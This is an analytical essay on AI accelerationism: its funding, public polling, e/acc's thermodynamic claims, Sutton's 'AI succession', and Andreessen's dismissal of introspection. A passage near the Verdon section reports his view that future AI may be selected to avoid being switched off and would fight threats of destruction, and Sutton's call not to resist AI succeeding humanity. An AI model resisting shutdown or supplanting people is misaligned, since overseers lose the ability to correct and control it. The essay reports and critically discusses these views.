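Critics attribute accelerationism to its backers' financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which are worth more if they can release products quickly and under few rules. Its two founders together gave $50 million to a network that campaigns for these conditions. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, has studied committees of this type, which his organisation calls "corporate supremacist".

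Andreessen had made the opposite accusation in June 2023, in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He based it on the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that two groups support bans on selling alcohol: Baptists, who sincerely believe that drink is harmful, and bootleggers, who want to sell it illegally without competition from shops. Andreessen thinks the AI debate has both groups. He sees the Baptists as people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers and shut out start-ups and free, openly published models. He also counts people whose salaries or grants depend on AI alarm as bootleggers. In his view, usually only the bootleggers get what they want.

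Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic is the largest known funder of the campaign for stricter rules, and it has much to lose to cheaper competitors. Karpf, a critic of Andreessen, makes a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei called for a slower race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and if everybody slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have also long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means making a product seem powerful by warning that it might endanger the world.

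Other evidence fits poorly with the claim that regulation protects big companies. OpenAI is as much an incumbent as Anthropic, yet its president is among the largest donors to the network that opposes regulation. If the claim were reliably true, he would be paying to weaken his own company's position. The RAISE Act applies only to developers of the largest models, so it places few burdens on most start-ups, and the Accord's commitments apply only to six very large companies. A company that wanted to hold back small rivals would ask for licences that everyone needed. Andreessen could answer that such rules tend to spread, and that a start-up trying to build the largest models would become subject to them just as it began to threaten the incumbents. That may happen, but he would need to show it for each law.

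The critics' explanation is also incomplete, because investors' interests explain Leading the Future's large funding better than they explain why anyone believes in accelerationism. Verdon and his friends began e/acc under pseudonyms and partly as a joke. Wealthy backers seem to have picked the parts of an existing doctrine that suited them and promoted those. They have little use for its ideas about physics, because they can campaign for a single national rulebook without them.

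Molly White told WYSU that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The record of donations supports this fairly well. Each side has rich backers who would gain if it won, so neither gains much by accusing the other of self-interest. Andreessen's holdings and the timing of Anthropic's share sale don't determine whether delaying AI would lead to deaths, as he says, or whether fast development is dangerous. But such interests are a good reason to check these claims more carefully, especially where only the companies hold the evidence.

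### What the public wants

Most Americans who have a view would rather AI developed more slowly. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Gallup asked a different question in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and so had no obvious reason to want a cautious answer. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

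Gallup asked people whether they would accept delay in return for safety. It did not mention that delay might also postpone medical treatments or let China take the lead, and accelerationists could fairly object that people would answer differently if it had. Neither poll asked how much slower people wanted AI to go.

In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills or the view from their house, without having any opinion about superintelligence. Still, accelerationists need those buildings and more electricity to run them, and the neighbours who oppose them are harder to dismiss as bootleggers.

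## Do physics and evolution give a reason to speed up?

Guillaume Verdon and Bayeslord, who founded e/acc, began from physics, whereas most voters judge AI by what they expect it to do to their bills, jobs and safety. The two founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), a list of short points that they say they put together quickly.

They rely on two terms from physics. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from outside, and it is high when energy has spread out evenly. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. A process dissipates free energy when it uses it up, usually as heat, and so produces entropy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

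1. Matter rearranges itself to capture free energy, which it uses to preserve and copy its own arrangement. Life began this way.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism continue this process. Intelligence finds resources faster than genetic change can, and markets move them to the companies and states that use them best.
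4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed growth up.

Verdon and Bayeslord describe matter as turning free energy into entropy when life began, but into "utility" in the civilisations they hope for. The change of word is important because producing entropy quickly, as a forest fire does, isn't generally considered progress. According to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Verdon accepted in a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, that e/acc does not aim to maximise entropy. That concession is sensible, but it weakens the link to thermodynamics, because the second law is about entropy, not usefulness.

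### England's inequality

The physics comes from *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) by Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England calculated how much heat a thing must give off when it copies itself. He started from the fact that the laws governing molecules work equally well in reverse, so a new bacterium could in principle fall apart into exactly the ingredients from which its parent built it. This is extremely unlikely, and England showed that the harder a change is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce.

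Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, gives the main result as an inequality:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

- Δs is the total entropy produced when one replicator makes one copy. It includes the change inside the system and the heat released into the surroundings, and Boltzmann's constant is the unit.
- g is the growth rate, meaning how many copies each replicator makes per unit of time.
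- δ is the decay rate, meaning how often a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Over a short time τ, the chance that one replicator becomes two is about gτ, and the chance that the new copy reverts is about δτ. Dividing the first chance by the second cancels τ and leaves g/δ.

In an earlier version of the paper, England (2012) applied this to a molecule of RNA that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years, or 35,000 hours. The logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5, so each copying must produce at least that much entropy. England put the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggest that the reaction gives off about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. The same reaction could not give off that much heat, so DNA could not copy itself this way at this speed.

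The inequality therefore rules out some kinds of replication, but it does not push matter towards using more energy. A replicator that produces a hundred times the minimum satisfies it just as well as one that produces the minimum. Doubling the growth rate raises the minimum by only ln 2, or about 0.7. As *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out, the minimum falls to zero when growth equals decay, so the inequality also allows a population that never grows. England's own example suggests efficiency rather than waste. He estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times its minimum heat, which he found remarkably low.

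Even this minimum may not apply to real replicators. Kolchinsky argues that no replicator can have both a fixed growth rate per copy and a fixed rate of decay back into its original ingredients. Thermodynamics links every reaction that makes a molecule to the same reaction in reverse. If most copies fell apart spontaneously into those ingredients, most would also have to form spontaneously from them, and the molecule would not be copying itself. Real replicators usually break down into different waste products, at a rate that has no fixed relation to the energy needed for copying.

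Kolchinsky replaces δ with the ordinary death rate of *E. coli*, about one cell in 2,000 per generation. The minimum dissipation is then 7.6, less than a cell causes by splitting a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. England had estimated that a dividing cell actually produces about 330 billion, more than 40 billion times that minimum. His own minimum was much higher because he assumed that a cell disappears only when all the bonds holding its proteins together break, which nobody has ever seen happen.

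Verdon and Bayeslord could reply that they meant a different idea of England's, "dissipative adaptation", which he set out in 2015. He proposed that when an outside source keeps driving matter, the matter may settle into arrangements that were good at absorbing energy as they formed. This comes closer to supporting their argument, but dissipation is only one of several factors in England's equations. Another is how easily matter can reach each arrangement. A tendency in some driven systems is not a law that all matter maximises its energy use, and applying it to an economy would take much more argument.

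### The Kardashev scale

Verdon measures progress on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying alien civilisations by their power use. In its usual modern form, a type I civilisation uses about as much power as reaches its planet from its star, type II uses the whole output of the star, and type III uses that of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan added intermediate values with the formula K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a value of about 0.73. Type I requires 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach type I in a little over three centuries.

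In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon advised a young man worried about AI to find the work that would do most to move civilisation up the Kardashev scale. The scale is objective, because power can be measured, but a watt that runs a prison camp counts as much as one that runs a hospital. A civilisation can also move up the scale while damaging its planet. If a type I civilisation produced all its power by nuclear fusion on Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet about five times as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Verdon does, however, want to move much of the computing into space.

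The scale also penalises efficiency. Verdon's company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that get 10,000 times more intelligence out of each watt. If it succeeded and people used the chips to do the same amount of thinking with less power, civilisation would move down the scale. Verdon responds by multiplying watts by intelligence per watt and treating total intelligence as the "ultimate good". This is a better goal, but power use alone no longer measures it, and thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer it to other goals.

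### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed in 1739 that writers on morals tend to move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The first four steps of the e/acc argument describe the world, and the fifth gives advice. To connect them, Verdon and Bayeslord need a further premise, such as "it is good to help along whatever the universe favours". A reader commenting on the *Notes* tested this premise with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return nutrients to the soil. A defender of e/acc would reply that the movement values life and intelligence, and that cancer destroys both. That is a fair answer, but it bases the value on caring about life, and physics only helps to work out how to get more of it.

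England's paper also gives a reason to doubt that the universe favours anything in the required sense. He writes that, in physics, the atoms of a bacterium have no more agency than those of the sugar it eats. An observer has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a bacterium before there is a "self" that replicates. People likewise have to decide what counts as a civilisation and which changes in it count as growth.

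The "is" and "ought" objection is sometimes unfair. The LessWrong post recounts an exchange in which Verdon said that people like friendship because evolution built that preference into them, and Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The post rightly defends Verdon, who was only explaining why people have the preference.

Verdon gave a more careful defence in the 2026 interview. Effective altruists often try to increase pleasure and reduce suffering, but he thinks both feelings are only a "biased and noisy estimator" of something more basic, the chance of surviving and passing on one's genes or ideas. He would rather measure that chance directly, arguing that people who chase pleasure end up with slot machines and drugs. He may be right about why pain evolved, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only for that reason. Few people would call it worthless for a nurse to give morphine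 to a dying man, even though it does nothing for his survival or his genes.

Persistence is also a poor reason to hurry. Suppose that a civilisation can expect to last a million years, and that hurrying would bring each of its later achievements forward by 50 years but add one percentage point to the chance that it soon destroys itself. It would give up 10,000 expected years of existence to get everything 50 years sooner. These numbers are invented, but with a future that long, even a small added risk outweighs a large gain in speed. Verdon replies that standing still is dangerous too, because a backward civilisation could not deflect an asteroid. But an asteroid as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs arrives only about once in 100 million years, so a century's delay would add roughly a one-in-a-million chance of such an impact. His more serious worry rests on politics rather than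 physics. He fears that only a world government could enforce a slowdown and that it would become a tyranny.

### Evolution and "accelerate or die"

Verdon's other main reply is that people must "accelerate or die". He predicts that those who embrace technology will pass on their genes and ideas, while those who refuse it will fade out. This reply does not depend on the universe having preferences. It avoids Hume's problem because it is advice to anyone who already wants a place in the future, but it does depend on the prediction being true.

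The argument looks doubtful for families. Hsu joked in the interview that people who dislike acceleration can always join the Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts technology. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today, while birth rates in most rich, technologically advanced countries are too low to keep the population steady. Verdon has a better case for states. Countries with weaker weapons have often lost their independence to countries with stronger ones, and the Amish can live as they do partly because the United States protects them. But this gives each country a reason to keep up with its rivals, not a reason to want everybody to go faster. The reason to keep up would disappear if the rivals could reliably slow down together.

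Verdon and Bayeslord also draw on the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. They conclude that a society should try many things at once and that heavy regulation slows progress by making everything alike. Hsu suggested, on behalf of people who worry about the risks, keeping as much variety as possible while reducing the chance of results that are disastrous for humans. Verdon rejected this, saying that breakthroughs are also rare and unpredictable, so suppressing extremes would prevent breakthroughs too.

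Fisher's result holds because a population has many members and the fitter ones replace the rest. An investor can use the same principle by backing 100 start-ups, each with a 10 per cent chance of returning 30 times her money. She can expect to triple her money even though about 90 of them fail. A civilisation that stakes everything on one such bet has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Verdon is right that caution sometimes prevents breakthroughs, but people can often limit the damage from failures without giving up variety. For example, a laboratory can test thousands of drug candidates on cells before anyone takes one.

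### Direction, speed and inevitability

Even if thermodynamics did favour growth, it would not determine how fast anyone should grow. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, which gives change a direction but no preferred speed. Firewood would release free energy if it burned, yet it can lie in a shed for decades. The second law permits both nuclear reactors, which release energy from splitting atoms gradually, and nuclear bombs, which release it almost at once. England's inequality does involve speed, but at most it gives the amount of dissipation that a given speed requires.

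The amount of energy a society captures also does not show whether it is developing the right things. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of accelerationism's optimism but objects to it on these grounds in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some can undo the harm that others cause. He does not expect the pursuit of profit to favor these technologies, so he thinks people have to choose them. In a 2026 debate with Verdon on the a16z crypto show, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he argued for "d/acc", a version of acceleration that takes more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

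A further difficulty is that slowing down also obeys physics. If governments agreed to stop training larger AI models, their inspectors and idle data centres would still follow the laws of thermodynamics, and evolution would still have produced the brains that made the decision. If the will of the universe is whatever happens, nobody can defy it, and urging people to follow it is pointless.

The best reply is that Verdon and Bayeslord are describing a long-run tendency. The *Notes* says that an adaptive system will outperform a static one "on sufficiently long timescales". A society could therefore ban a technology for a while, but it would eventually lose to societies that had not. This is a reasonable prediction about permanent stagnation, but it is much less useful for judging a two-year pause, after which the society could go on adapting.

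Verdon wavers about how much people can change. He told Manifold that "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", and later in the same interview that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He also credited e/acc with helping to prevent excessive regulation of AI. Perhaps he means, as he came close to saying, that people cannot choose where progress leads but can choose how much suffering they cause on the way. That is a respectable view, but he had dismissed suffering as "not even an objective thing" in physics, so he would need another source of values to explain why people should avoid it.

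### Whom is progress for?

Suppose that in a thousand years machines capture most of the Sun's energy and the last human has died peacefully. Accelerationists disagree about whether this would be a success.

Nick Land wrote in his 1994 essay "Meltdown" that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He would welcome that outcome, or at least not mourn it. He promises people nothing in return for their help, so a reader who cares about people has no reason to help.

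Verdon is friendlier to humans but does not tie value to them. In the *Notes*, he and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that a mind may run on silicon as well as on brain cells. They compare human-centred moral views to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The comparison is weak because that belief was a mistake about astronomy, and a woman who cares more about her children than about strangers is not making a mistake of that kind. By 2026 Verdon expected several kinds of successor to coexist, including genetically altered humans, people merged with machines, and machines with no human part. He said he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" and thought human biology still had a great deal of unexplored potential. Still, a solar system full of machines would score very well on his scale even if it had no people in it.

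It also matters whether those machines would feel anything. Verdon and Bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but not conscious, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this. If consciousness uses energy and adds nothing to performance, competition would tend to remove it. They say they want to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, but measuring energy use or persistence would not detect its loss.

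Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training software through rewards, reaches a similar position while relying much less on physics. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not to resist it. He gave a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no common government or point of view that could settle the question for everyone, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. Sutton suggests that people could think of these beings as their offspring and be proud of them.

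Sutton's prediction may well be right, but that doesn't settle whether people should be proud. Parents are usually glad to be outlived by their children partly because they have passed on some of what they care about. If AI systems inherited nothing that people value, the comparison with children would fail. Sutton thinks people should try to give AI good values, as they do with children, and that would presumably take time. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want succession to come in 300 years instead of 30.

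Marc Andreessen would consider the empty solar system a disaster. In "Why AI Will Save the World", he described AI as computer code that people build, own and control, and said that it is not alive and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. On this view, AI is a better tool rather than a successor, and progress is for the people who use it. This is the most attractive of the four positions for most people, but it depends on people staying in control.

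Verdon accepts that present AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence", but his theory suggests that future ones might. He thinks that everything that lasts has been selected for its ability to keep itself going. If that applies to software, systems that avoid being switched off will tend to outlast those that do not. Andreessen cannot accept this and still compare AI to a toaster. Verdon hopes that trade would give such machines a reason to cooperate with people, as it does for companies, and he warns that threatening to destroy them would provoke a fight.

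## Is introspection a handicap?

Andreessen expects company founders to drive progress, and in March 2026 he said that the best of them do not look inward. He had barely mentioned introspection in his manifesto, but he openly attacked it in an interview with David Senra, who reads biographies of entrepreneurs for his podcast *Founders*.

In the transcript of The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on the Mindset of Great Founders* (2026), Senra admires Andreessen for having no "levels of introspection", and Andreessen answers, "Yes, zero, as little as possible." He says that people who dwell on the past get stuck there, both at work and at home. By his account, Western civilisation invented the individual several hundred years ago, and for a long time individuals simply built companies and empires. Then, in what he calls a "guilt based whammy", Sigmund Freud and his followers in Vienna taught them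 in the 1910s and 1920s to feel guilty, criticise themselves and look backwards.

Transcripts of the recording differ on one number. Most journalists quoted Andreessen as saying that 400 years ago "it never would have occurred to anybody to be introspective". The a16z Show's transcript and the passage in Michaelson's *It Matters that Marc Andreessen is Sometimes Really Dumb* also have 400, but the transcripts on two other sites, Versolexis and Sozai's *Marc Andreessen*, have "100 years ago". The larger number is more likely, because a hundred years before the interview was 1926, and by Andreessen's own dating Freud had done his work by then. Versolexis also wrongly credits Andreessen with Senra's remark that Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, never woke up thinking about his "internal self" and just wanted to build more Walmarts.

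Andreessen qualified his view within a minute or two. He thought introspection was probably linked to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety, anger and sadness easily. He said many of the best founders have almost no neuroticism, but some great entrepreneurs are very neurotic. Fortune (2023) reported that he had earlier listed low neuroticism among the traits of disruptive founders on the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's podcast, because neurotic people might not handle the stress.

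After thousands of people mocked the clip, Andreessen became less moderate. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge collected his replies on X in an article that also appears on Digitpatrox as *Marc Andreessen is a philosophical zombie*. In one reply, he defined introspection as "neuroticism x narcissism x thumbsucking". In another, he wrote that people who look for an inner self are chasing an imaginary concept.

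Technology leaders were divided. Michaelson reports that Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, was critical, while Elon Musk wrote that reinforcing "negative neural pathways via therapy or introspection is a recipe for misery". According to TBPN Digest's *David Senra on the Founders podcast, Marc Andreessen going viral* (2026), Senra defended the idea by distinguishing thinking, which solves problems, from introspection, which he treats as rumination about oneself. Rumination is repetitive, distressed dwelling on oneself that leads to no decision. Hardly anybody recommends it, so Senra's definition makes introspection easy to argue against. People disagree about asking why one acted badly in order to act better next time, which fits neither of his categories.

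Andreessen made separate claims about history, the mind and founders, and any of them could be true even if the others were false. For example, introspection could be useful or bad for business whether Freud invented it or Socrates had already practised it.

### Self-examination before Freud

The historical claim is false. Greeks carved "Know thyself" on the temple of Apollo at Delphi, and Socrates told the jury at his trial in 399 BC that the unexamined life was not worth living. Futrelle (2026), in *Marc Andreessen’s Dangerously Unexamined Life*, adds Marcus Aurelius, who kept the notebook of self-correction now known as the *Meditations* while ruling the Roman Empire. The philosopher Seneca, one of the richest men in Rome, wrote that he reviewed his whole day each night and asked which of his faults he had resisted. In his *Confessions*, written around AD 400, Augustine tries to work out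 why he stole pears as a boy when he was not hungry. UnHerd also cites China, where Mencius taught people to seek the "lost heart".

Ordinary people examined themselves too. In 1215 the Catholic Church told all adult members to confess at least once a year, which meant going back over their conduct and naming what they had done wrong.

The journalist Ian Leslie thinks the critics overstated their case. In *Against Introspection*, Leslie (2026) argues that Andreessen was talking about doers, mostly entrepreneurs, and that many of the counterexamples are philosophers. He also distinguishes self-improvement from self-discovery. On his account, Marcus Aurelius wanted to behave better, Aquinas studied himself only as an example of a human being, and neither believed his inner life was unique and fascinating in its own right. Leslie agrees that Europeans invented the relentless searching of the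 self, but he credits Martin Luther in Wittenberg, 400 years before Freud's heyday in Vienna.

Leslie has a point about self-discovery, and therapy as a mass practice is a twentieth-century development. But his distinction doesn't help Andreessen much. Andreessen complained that people feel guilt, criticise themselves and look backwards, not that they find themselves too fascinating, and Seneca, Augustine and medieval parish priests all recommended at least one of those habits. Freud was, if anything, sceptical of ordinary introspection, because he thought that people hide their real motives from themselves and need an analyst to find them.

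Leslie also notes that dating introspection to Luther weakens the rest of Andreessen's argument, because Protestantism and capitalist enterprise developed together. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that Protestants who anxiously watched themselves for signs of salvation became methodical workers and savers. Economists still dispute whether this made Protestant regions richer. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann (2009) found that higher literacy could explain why Protestant areas of nineteenth-century Prussia were more prosperous. Whatever the cause, a culture of intense self-scrutiny did not stop people from starting businesses. Benjamin Franklin, who built a printing business, kept a little book in which he marked his failures in thirteen virtues. John D. Rockefeller, a devout Baptist and the founder of Standard Oil, recalled telling himself in bed at night as a young man not to let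 success go to his head.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists give Andreessen more help than historians do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one study they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

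Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior much as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. But they accepted that a person usually knows what she feels, what she is paying attention to and what she plans to do. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) narrowed the finding further, arguing that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking while they work on a problem, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards for causes they never noticed.

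Looking for reasons can also make a decision worse. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams, and compared the ratings with those of trained tasters. The correlation was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams, but 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler thought that the second group had focused on reasons that were easy to put into words and then changed their ratings to match. Trained tasters are a questionable standard for what other people should enjoy, but the experiment shows that analysing a preference can change it, sometimes for the worse.

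Andreessen relies on a more radical book, *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) by Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School. Chater argues that the mind has no hidden depths and that the brain makes up each belief and motive when a person needs it, using memories of what it made up before. One of his best pieces of evidence is an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), who showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, most readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

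If Chater is right, searching for a buried true self wastes time and, in psychoanalysis, patients' money. But that doesn't mean people should stop reviewing what they did. A founder who wonders why three engineers resigned in a month can investigate without searching her unconscious, by reading their letters, checking what happened the week before and asking them.

Chater's view is also awkward for confident people. If people make up their reasons as they go along, a founder who explains why he is sure about a market may be doing the same, so he needs more outside checking. Andreessen seems partly aware of this. He told Senra that he likes to think he is competing with himself, but he called this a "story" and said he was suspicious of the idea that changing the world was his real motive. This is fairly good introspection, and it is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's findings.

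### Brooding and debriefing

Musk's claim that introspection makes people miserable is true of some kinds of introspection. Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell (1999) noticed that psychologists' questionnaires on self-attention didn't separate people who think about themselves because they are worried from people who do so because they are curious. Trapnell and Campbell called the first habit rumination and the second reflection. Ruminators tended to be neurotic, while reflective people tended to score high on openness to experience, the trait of enjoying new ideas. The link Andreessen draws between introspection and neuroticism is therefore right for rumination but mostly wrong for reflection.

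Wendy Treynor, Richard Gonzalez and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) followed more than a thousand adults for a year. People who brooded, for instance asking themselves why they couldn't handle things better, tended to be more depressed at the start and a year later. People who deliberately tried to understand their feelings were also somewhat more depressed at the start, but tended to be less depressed a year later. These are only correlations, and people who were going to recover anyway may have been more able to reflect calmly.

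Reflection does not reliably produce self-knowledge either. Anthony Grant, John Franklin and Peter Langford (2002) measured how much people reflected and, separately, how clearly they felt they understood themselves. Participants who had kept diaries reflected more than others but reported less insight. Andreessen could fairly cite this finding against anyone who thinks more introspection is always better.

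The questions people ask themselves seem to matter more than how long they spend on them. Ed Watkins and Michelle Moulds (2005) had depressed patients think about themselves either abstractly, focusing on causes and meanings, or concretely, focusing on what they were experiencing. The patients came up with better solutions to social problems after thinking concretely. Asking "What exactly happened, and what came next?" is apparently safer than asking "Why am I like this?"

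Armies, airlines and hospitals routinely hold debriefs after an exercise or operation, in which the people involved discuss concrete questions about what they intended, what happened and what they should change. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) conducted a meta-analysis of debriefs, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants. They included only debriefs in which participants took an active part, aimed to learn rather than to grade performance, discussed specific events and used more than one source of information.

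On average, debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical person or team that held a debrief did better than about three-quarters of those that did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli put the improvement at roughly 20 to 25 per cent. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect, 0.79 standard deviations, but their analysis overlaps with the earlier one and so is not independent confirmation.

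These effects are large given how little time debriefs take. An hour a month is well under 1 per cent of a team's working time. But founders would probably gain less than the participants did. Most of the studies were of training exercises and simulations, where people find out quickly whether they did well and then try a similar task again. A founder may wait five years to learn whether she chose the right market, and by then she cannot go back and choose again. Participants in a debrief also hear facts from other people, so some of the benefit probably comes from better information rather than reflection.

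Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi (2005) found that Israeli soldiers improved more over a series of navigation exercises when they reviewed both their successes and their mistakes than when they reviewed only their mistakes. This supports a milder version of Andreessen's complaint, since people who look back only to find fault miss what they could learn from their successes.

### What founders' biographies leave out

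Senra has read about 410 biographies of entrepreneurs and says their lack of introspection surprised him most. *Just Introspect It* (Prabhchintan, 2026) quotes his post on X that "Great men of history had little to no introspection". Leslie has a similar impression of high achievers. He notes that Paul McCartney is least interesting when talking about himself, and that Tony Blair said he didn't spend much time psychoanalysing himself.

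Even if they are right about the people in the books, Senra cannot compare winners with losers, because publishers seldom commission biographies of founders whose companies failed early. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 founders, 800 rarely introspect and 200 often do. If 1.5 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second succeed, they produce 12 and 4 great companies respectively. Three-quarters of the biographies would then describe founders who rarely introspect, although those who often do were a third more likely to succeed. Someone who read only about the winners could not tell whether introspection helps or harms founders.

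The bias is worse if unreflective founders take bigger risks. Jerker Denrell (2003), who studies how organisations learn, pointed out that risky practices produce both the best and the worst results. Since the worst companies disappear, people who study the survivors overestimate how well risky practices work. Andreessen recognised a related problem in another interview two weeks later, when he said that the advice to back great founders is "somewhat tautological" because investors call founders great once they have had great outcomes.

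Biographies are also a poor measure of introspection, because a person can examine himself without telling anyone. Even Senra's own examples are doubtful. TBPN Digest lists Jim Clark, who founded three billion-dollar technology companies, as a man who put action first. But Clark started his first company at 38 and said he had been a loser until then, which is at least a candid self-assessment. Walton reflected on a mistake without ruminating on it. He lost his first successful shop because he had signed a lease without an option to renew it. In his autobiography he blamed himself, said he had learned to read leases carefully, and added that he had never been one to dwell on reverses.

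Better evidence comes from Hao Zhao and Scott Seibert (2006), who combined 23 studies of entrepreneurs and managers. The entrepreneurs were less neurotic and more open to experience than the managers, by a little over a third of a standard deviation on each trait. Andreessen is therefore probably right that founders tend to be calm. But Trapnell and Campbell found that reflective people tend to be open to experience, so founders may well brood less and reflect more than managers. Zhao and Seibert did not measure introspection directly, and their comparison does not show that calm people build better companies.

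Even if introspection made founders less successful, it could still be good for them. Andreessen told Senra about founders who took psychedelic drugs under stress, came back much more at peace, quit their companies and sometimes became surfing instructors in Indonesia. He complained about this to Huberman, who asked how he knew that they weren't happier. "Yeah, but their company is failing," Andreessen replied. An investor in the company has good reason to see it that way, but a founder who leaves to teach surfing may have found out that he never wanted to run a company.

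### The hot stove

Andreessen gave a much better argument on 30 March, when Harry Stebbings interviewed him for 20VC's *Marc Andreessen on The Future of Venture Capital* (2026). When Stebbings suggested that people learn from their mistakes, Andreessen agreed but said that this is sometimes the problem. An investor loses money on a company and decides never to invest in that field again. She later turns down a good company in the same field, believing that she is being responsible. Investors had lost money on internet search in the 1990s before Google appeared. They also lost money on AI repeatedly, and Andreessen recalls that everybody considered the field dead when he studied computer science in the late 1980s.

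Denrell and James March had analysed this mistake in 2001 and called it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. The effect arises because people decide whether to try something again by how it went last time. An investor who overrates a field keeps investing in it and learns from her losses, while one who underrates it stays away and gets no further results that could correct her. Pessimistic errors therefore accumulate. Denrell and March showed with mathematical models that this makes people avoid new and risky options even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

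The start-ups described earlier triple an investor's money on average, because one in ten returns 30 times the stake and the rest return nothing. An investor who quits after her first loss will make only one investment 90 per cent of the time. On average she will make about 1.1 investments and can expect a profit of 2.2 stakes. If she made 50 investments regardless of losses, she could expect a profit of 100 stakes. A more patient investor may still give up on this excellent field, because ten investments in a row will all fail 35 per cent of the time, and 20 in a row will all fail 12 per cent of the time.

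Andreessen describes the same problem as two kinds of mistake. An investor makes a mistake of commission when she puts $10 million into a company that fails, and a mistake of omission when she turns down Google and misses $100 billion. He says venture capitalists should always worry more about omission. His example exaggerates the difference because it compares an ordinary loss with one of the best investments in history. With the odds above, turning down an average company costs $20 million in expected profit for every $10 million not invested. That is still a good reason to prefer his rule, since an investor can lose no more than she put in.

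### Less reflection or better reflection?

Andreessen's remedy is to forget old losses, and he tells his partners they "no longer have to pay for that sin". He also recommends an internet meme that roughly advises people to do things, shrug off the result and do the next thing. This can work. Denrell and March found that people who learn slowly or remember unreliably take more new and risky options, but also stay longer with options that really are bad.

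An investor who reasons well can avoid both errors. Suppose she starts out thinking that a field is equally likely to be good, with the odds above, or hopeless, with no winners. After one loss, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is good from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. The next investment still has an expected return of 1.4 times the stake, so she should make it. The investor who quit after one loss drew far too much from it. The expected return falls below the stake only after seven losses in a row, and she might go on a little longer because she also learns something from each attempt. After 40 straight losses, the chance that the field is good is about 1.5 per cent, but an investor who forgets every loss would still make the forty-first investment.

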